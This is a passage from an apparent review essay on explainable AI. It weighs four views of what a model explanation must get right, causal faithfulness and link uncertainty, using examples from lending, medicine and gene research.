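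The same explanation can help one predictor and harm another, perhaps because some predictors are already more accurate than others. If the explanation's implications are right 65% of the time, a predictor that would otherwise be right 55% of the time does better by following it, while one that would otherwise be right 80% of the time does worse. Testing explanations only on weak predictors could therefore make them look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* contrasts its findings with a positive result by Mayne and colleagues, also from 2026, and suggests that different tasks may explain the disagreement. If so, a model's explanations would need to be tested on the kind of question people intend to use them for.

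An explanation that predicts all of a model's answers may not describe how the model reached them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that standard training does not tie a model's written reasoning to the computation behind its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires its steps to match the model's internal steps.

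A model's explanation of how it multiplied 12 by 15 might be that it added 120 and 60. Someone who believed this would correctly predict its answer to 12 × 16, but the prediction would be just as good if the model had used another method. To check the explanation, a researcher could find the activations that seem to represent 120, change them to represent 130, and see whether the answer rises from 180 to 190.

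## Must an explanation be true of the world?

An explanation of how a language model multiplied two numbers only has to be true of the model. The requirement is less clear for an explanation of a model that predicts gum disease, because readers may want to learn about the model, the disease, or both. Researchers hold at least four views on what such an explanation must get right.

### The true causal model as the standard

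Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, takes the strictest view. Karimi, who also led the work on causal recourse, reduces what people ask of explainable AI to six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms function?
5. Why does the model make a specific decision?
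6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

The first two belong to Pearl's level of association, the next two to intervention and the last two to counterfactuals. Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it fully matches the prediction of M, the true structural causal model. Two theorems use this definition:

- Sufficiency: if no variable is its own indirect cause, no confounder is unmeasured and the noise variables are well defined, full access to M is enough to answer all six questions.
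- Necessity: if another model M̂ differs from M in even one equation or in the distribution of the noise, there is at least one of the six questions that M̂ cannot answer accurately and completely.

Sufficiency holds because a structural causal model determines the distribution of the data, the result of every intervention and the answer to every counterfactual question. Necessity needs a further assumption, that the six questions tell any two models apart:

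for any M ≠ M̂, there is a question Q with Q(M) ≠ Q(M̂).

Given the definition, the conclusion follows from this assumption alone. The correct answer to a question Q is Q(M), and M̂ answers some Q differently, so it is wrong about that question. The proof uses no facts about explanations or the people who read them.

The assumption can also fail. For example, one model might be Y := X + U, where U is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and another Y := X + 2U, where U is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/4. The two models make the same predictions for every observation, intervention and counterfactual, because they differ only in the units of the noise. The theorem therefore needs a rule that counts such models as one.

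Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and says that they define an ideal. The Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error, is a similar ideal in prediction, which researchers rarely reach but keep trying to approximate. This is a fair defence of having a standard, but it does not show that people need the whole of M. Even the best classification does not require the true probabilities. A doctor who puts the chance of a disease at 60% when it is really 90% gives the same yes-or-no diagnosis. Similarly, in two of the three worlds with the same data, A and C, raising X has no effect on Y. An analyst who mistakes one of these two for the other still gives correct advice to anyone who hopes to raise Y by raising X. The theorem guarantees that a wrong model fails on some question, but people may never ask that question.

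McCormick's *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) offers a weaker standard. Evidence settles a question if every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer, even if the mechanisms differ in other ways. If the answers vary within limits, the evidence partly settles the question, as with the drug whose effect could only be narrowed to a range from hospital records. An explanation can meet this standard even if nobody knows the true causal model.

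The assumption of no unmeasured confounders is odd in a theorem about people who already have M, because the full model includes the joint distribution of the noise variables and so already describes any hidden common cause. The assumption matters to people who have to learn M from data, and it can lead them to a wrong conclusion. Suppose an analyst has records from world A, where a hidden variable causes both X and Y, and knows that X came first. The time order rules out world C, and assuming no hidden confounder rules out world A. Only world B is left, so the analyst concludes that raising X by one raises Y by one, when in fact it has no effect on Y.

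Karimi acknowledges this danger and concedes that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. The proposal replaces one hard problem with another, but Karimi thinks researchers should work openly on the second instead of inventing more explanation methods that nobody can check. Approximate causal models would be good enough for many purposes.

The argument also depends on which system M describes. In the theorems, M describes the process that generated the data, but elsewhere Karimi says that questions about a network's internals should be answered with the network's own causal model, whose variables are its layers and outputs. This makes the position more plausible, and M is then available for questions 3 and 4, since the code and weights contain every equation. But nobody can read billions of weights as an explanation, and Karimi agrees that people need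 a simplified version in concepts they understand. The theorems concern exact models, so they do not determine how accurate a simplification has to be.

### Explaining only the model

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would give up on explaining the world through a model. Karimi is one of the paper's many authors, and the two positions start from the same worry. Methods that explain an opaque model after training describe how the model processes information, and what is true of the model may be false of the world. Yet words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" lead people to hear claims about the world. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that developers should keep these methods for tasks such as debugging, and that experts should test a model's outputs separately before anybody relies on them. They distinguish four kinds of explanation:

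| | About the model | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Type 1: correctly identifies a cause inside the model | Type 3: correctly identifies a cause inside the model, but wrongly implies that it is a cause in the world |
| Correlational | Type 2: wrongly presents a correlation inside the model as a cause | Type 4: presents a correlation inside the model as an explanation of something in the world |

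Suppose that entering yellow fingertips in a patient's record raises a model's predicted risk of gum disease. Reporting this effect is type 1, and concluding that the stain harms gums is type 3. Now suppose that one unit inside the model is active whenever the predicted risk is high, but nothing else in the model uses its output. Calling this unit the source of the prediction is type 2, and treating it as a clue to how gum disease develops is type 4.

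Three of the four types are mistakes, and the table omits causes inside the model that are also causes in the world, as smoking might be. Afroogh and colleagues allow claims about such causes, but only with evidence of causal structure and of a relation that holds across environments. Without that evidence, they regard attributions as "hypothesis-generating hints" at best.

Afroogh and colleagues discuss a study of a language model that assigned protocols for brain scans, in which heatmaps marked the words that contributed most to each decision. Removing these words made the model much less accurate, but experts found that the heatmaps often missed the clinically decisive facts. Afroogh and colleagues first present this as a case of explanations that misrepresented the model. However, the removal test suggests that the model may have relied on the wrong words, in which case the heatmaps were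 useful explanations of type 1. They raise this possibility later in the paper and say it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation was at fault.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that current methods can't be defended as only meant to describe the model, because companies sell them to win the trust of doctors and other professionals who make decisions about the real world. Relabelling the methods as descriptions of the model would therefore not be enough. In Tešić and Hahn's second experiment, even an explicit warning did not bring people's causal recommendations down to the level of the control groups. Afroogh and colleagues would give users expert-verified outputs instead of explanations. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works.

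The comparison with acetaminophen is a good one, but it supports less than they need. Researchers tested acetaminophen by giving it to people, which is an intervention. Experts can verify a model's predictions without intervening. Experts who compared the pneumonia model with hospital records would have confirmed that asthma patients seldom died. Separate verification supports a claim about the effect of an action only if somebody tries the action. Afroogh and colleagues also expect that relying on experts could slow deployment, introduce a discipline's biases and give powerful interests a way to control the process.

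### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

Lipton hoped, more modestly, that interpreting a model would suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. On this view, an explanation can be useful even if it is false of the world. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed 51 publications and found only three that openly defended this view. They prefer to build explanations on causal concepts from the start.

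Carloni and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases that Zednik and Boelsen used to defend the view in *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the first, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a counterfactual explanation shows that twice the income would have led to approval. Because the model itself makes the decision, the explanation is a perfect guide to what the bank would do, but only if a higher income leaves the rest of the application unchanged. In the second, a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of type 2 diabetes, and the explanation shows that a lower weight would reduce the predicted risk. This is only a reason to investigate, because the model only approximates the patient's body and losing weight might not prevent diabetes.

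Any list of inputs, even a random one, can supply hypotheses. Zednik and Boelsen claim that explainable AI makes research more efficient. If so, experiments chosen with its help should succeed more often than others, which can be tested. Suppose 40 of 1,000 genes affect a disease and a biologist can test 50. If she chose at random, she would find two on average. If she chose at random from an explanation's list of 200 genes that included all 40, she would find ten on average. Four out of five of her hypotheses would still be wrong, but she would find five times as many of the genes as she would without the list.

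A simple table of correlations might identify the same 200 genes, in which case the explanation has added nothing. The list could also be worse than chance. If the disease alters the activity of 50 other genes, and these predict the disease better than its causes do, they could fill the first 50 places on the list, and every experiment would fail. The biologist could not detect this problem from the model's accuracy, which would still be high.

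In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls the problem in such cases *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he could run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could divide a city, but not that they divided any actual city. Researchers tested that only many years later and found some limited support. The model's rule was simple and fully known all along, so making a model transparent does not by itself provide the missing evidence.

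Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs has a strong link, because doctors already knew a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer.
- Deep Patient, which predicts many diseases from medical records, has a weaker one. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about who will fall ill. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests.
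- A network that guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs has a very weak link to the causes of orientation. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight man, it identified which was which 91% of the time. Its developers saw this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

A hypothesis from a model is therefore better than a guess if evidence from outside the model supports it. For the biologist, this could be evidence that a gene's activity changes before the disease begins, or that experiments confirmed a good share of the method's earlier hypotheses.

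Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that machine-learning models already have a link to the world because they are grounded in data. In her view, we lack understanding because we are uncertain about the causal mechanisms behind the patterns the models find. The skin-cancer network, for example, has a strong link to diagnosis, but a mole's appearance is an effect of cancer, so bleaching the mole would not cure the patient. Sullivan could reply that a link has to suit the question, so evidence good enough for diagnosis may be useless for treatment. On either account, further tests of accuracy do little to help someone looking for causes.

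Even an experiment may fail to expose a wrong hypothesis. McCormick gives the example of the miasma theory, which held that bad air causes disease. Foul smells predicted outbreaks, and sanitation often improved people's health, so the theory survived for a long time. But removing sewage removes both the smell and the germs, so an improvement in health fits the miasma theory as well as the germ theory. A better experiment would have removed only the smell or only the germs.

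McCormick thinks that language models make this problem worse because they can quickly turn many possible mechanisms into one fluent story. A claim about a mechanism should therefore come with at least one of three things: the assumptions that make the question answerable, tests that can rule out rival mechanisms, or an account of the rivals that remain. A biologist, for example, could list whether each gene might be a cause of the disease, an effect of it or neither, and then choose experiments that distinguish these possibilities. Boge and Mosig (2025) similarly argue in *Put it to the Test* that explanations of AI can lead to genuine scientific understanding when they are suitably embedded in a research process.

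### Letting the purpose decide

On the fourth view, what an explanation must get right depends on what its reader wants to do. Chen and colleagues made the same point about attributions. Even Karimi partly accepts it, allowing that correlations may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, but not to enable interventions. Sullivan adds, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that when a mistake would do more harm, researchers need stronger evidence from outside the model and more transparency about the model itself.

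On this view, the purpose that counts should be the reader's. Otherwise a bank could declare that its explanations describe only its model, while knowing that customers will take them as advice. The purpose only determines which claim has to be true. "A higher income would have changed our decision" is a claim about the model, while "A higher income would make you more likely to repay" is a claim about the customer. Either can be false, whatever the bank intended. A bank that expects customers to read the first as the second should say whether it has evidence for the second.

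### An auditor, an applicant and a biologist

The four views give different results for an auditor checking a lender's rule, an applicant the lender has rejected, and a biologist choosing which genes to test.

| View | Auditor | Applicant | Biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true causal model is necessary | Too strict for the rule itself, but partly right about indirect discrimination | Partly right about advice | Demands the result before the research |
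| Explain only the model and test other claims separately | Enough for the rule itself | Enough to contest the decision, but not to act | Works if the tests are experiments |
| Explanations supply hypotheses | Adds little, because the auditor can run the rule | Too risky | Works if the list beats simple correlations |
| The purpose decides | Depends on whether the question is about the rule or its inputs | Depends on whether the aim is to contest, be accepted or improve | A useful list need not be mostly right |

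Suppose the lender uses the rule from the recourse example and approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance is at least $225,000. The auditor wants to know whether gender affects the decision. The explanation that the rule does not use gender is true, and the auditor can confirm it by reading the rule, without knowing anything about what causes repayment.

The auditor may also ask whether women are worse off under this rule. Suppose pay discrimination has lowered a woman's salary by $10,000, and that people save 30% of their salary, so her balance is $3,000 lower. Her score is then 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = $25,000 lower. If she would have scored $240,000 without the discrimination, she scores $215,000 and the lender rejects her. An explanation of the rule alone cannot show this. The auditor needs to know how discrimination affects salaries and how salaries affect savings, but does not need the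 complete causal model that Karimi describes.

An explanation of the rule is enough for the rejected applicant only if she wants to contest the decision. Having experts certify that the rule is accurate for most people would not help her contest it, because the lender may have recorded her balance wrongly. If she wants to be accepted next time, or to really improve, she also needs causal knowledge.

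An untested hypothesis is a poor basis for deciding what to do. The biologist can tolerate being wrong four times out of five because she can run 50 experiments. An applicant advised to take a second job for a year to qualify for a loan may get only one attempt, and she bears the consequences if the advice is wrong. Advice to her therefore needs much stronger evidence than a suggestion to a laboratory does.

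The biologist wants the true causal model of the disease, but her research has yet to find it. She may not even need an explanation that is faithful to the predictive model. In Chen and colleagues' leukaemia simulation, the scores that were less faithful to the model found more of the true genes. She can judge a list of genes by whether it leads to more successful experiments than a table of correlations would. But once she claims in print that one of the genes drives the disease, the list's success rate is no longer relevant, and she has to show that changing that gene's activity changes the disease.
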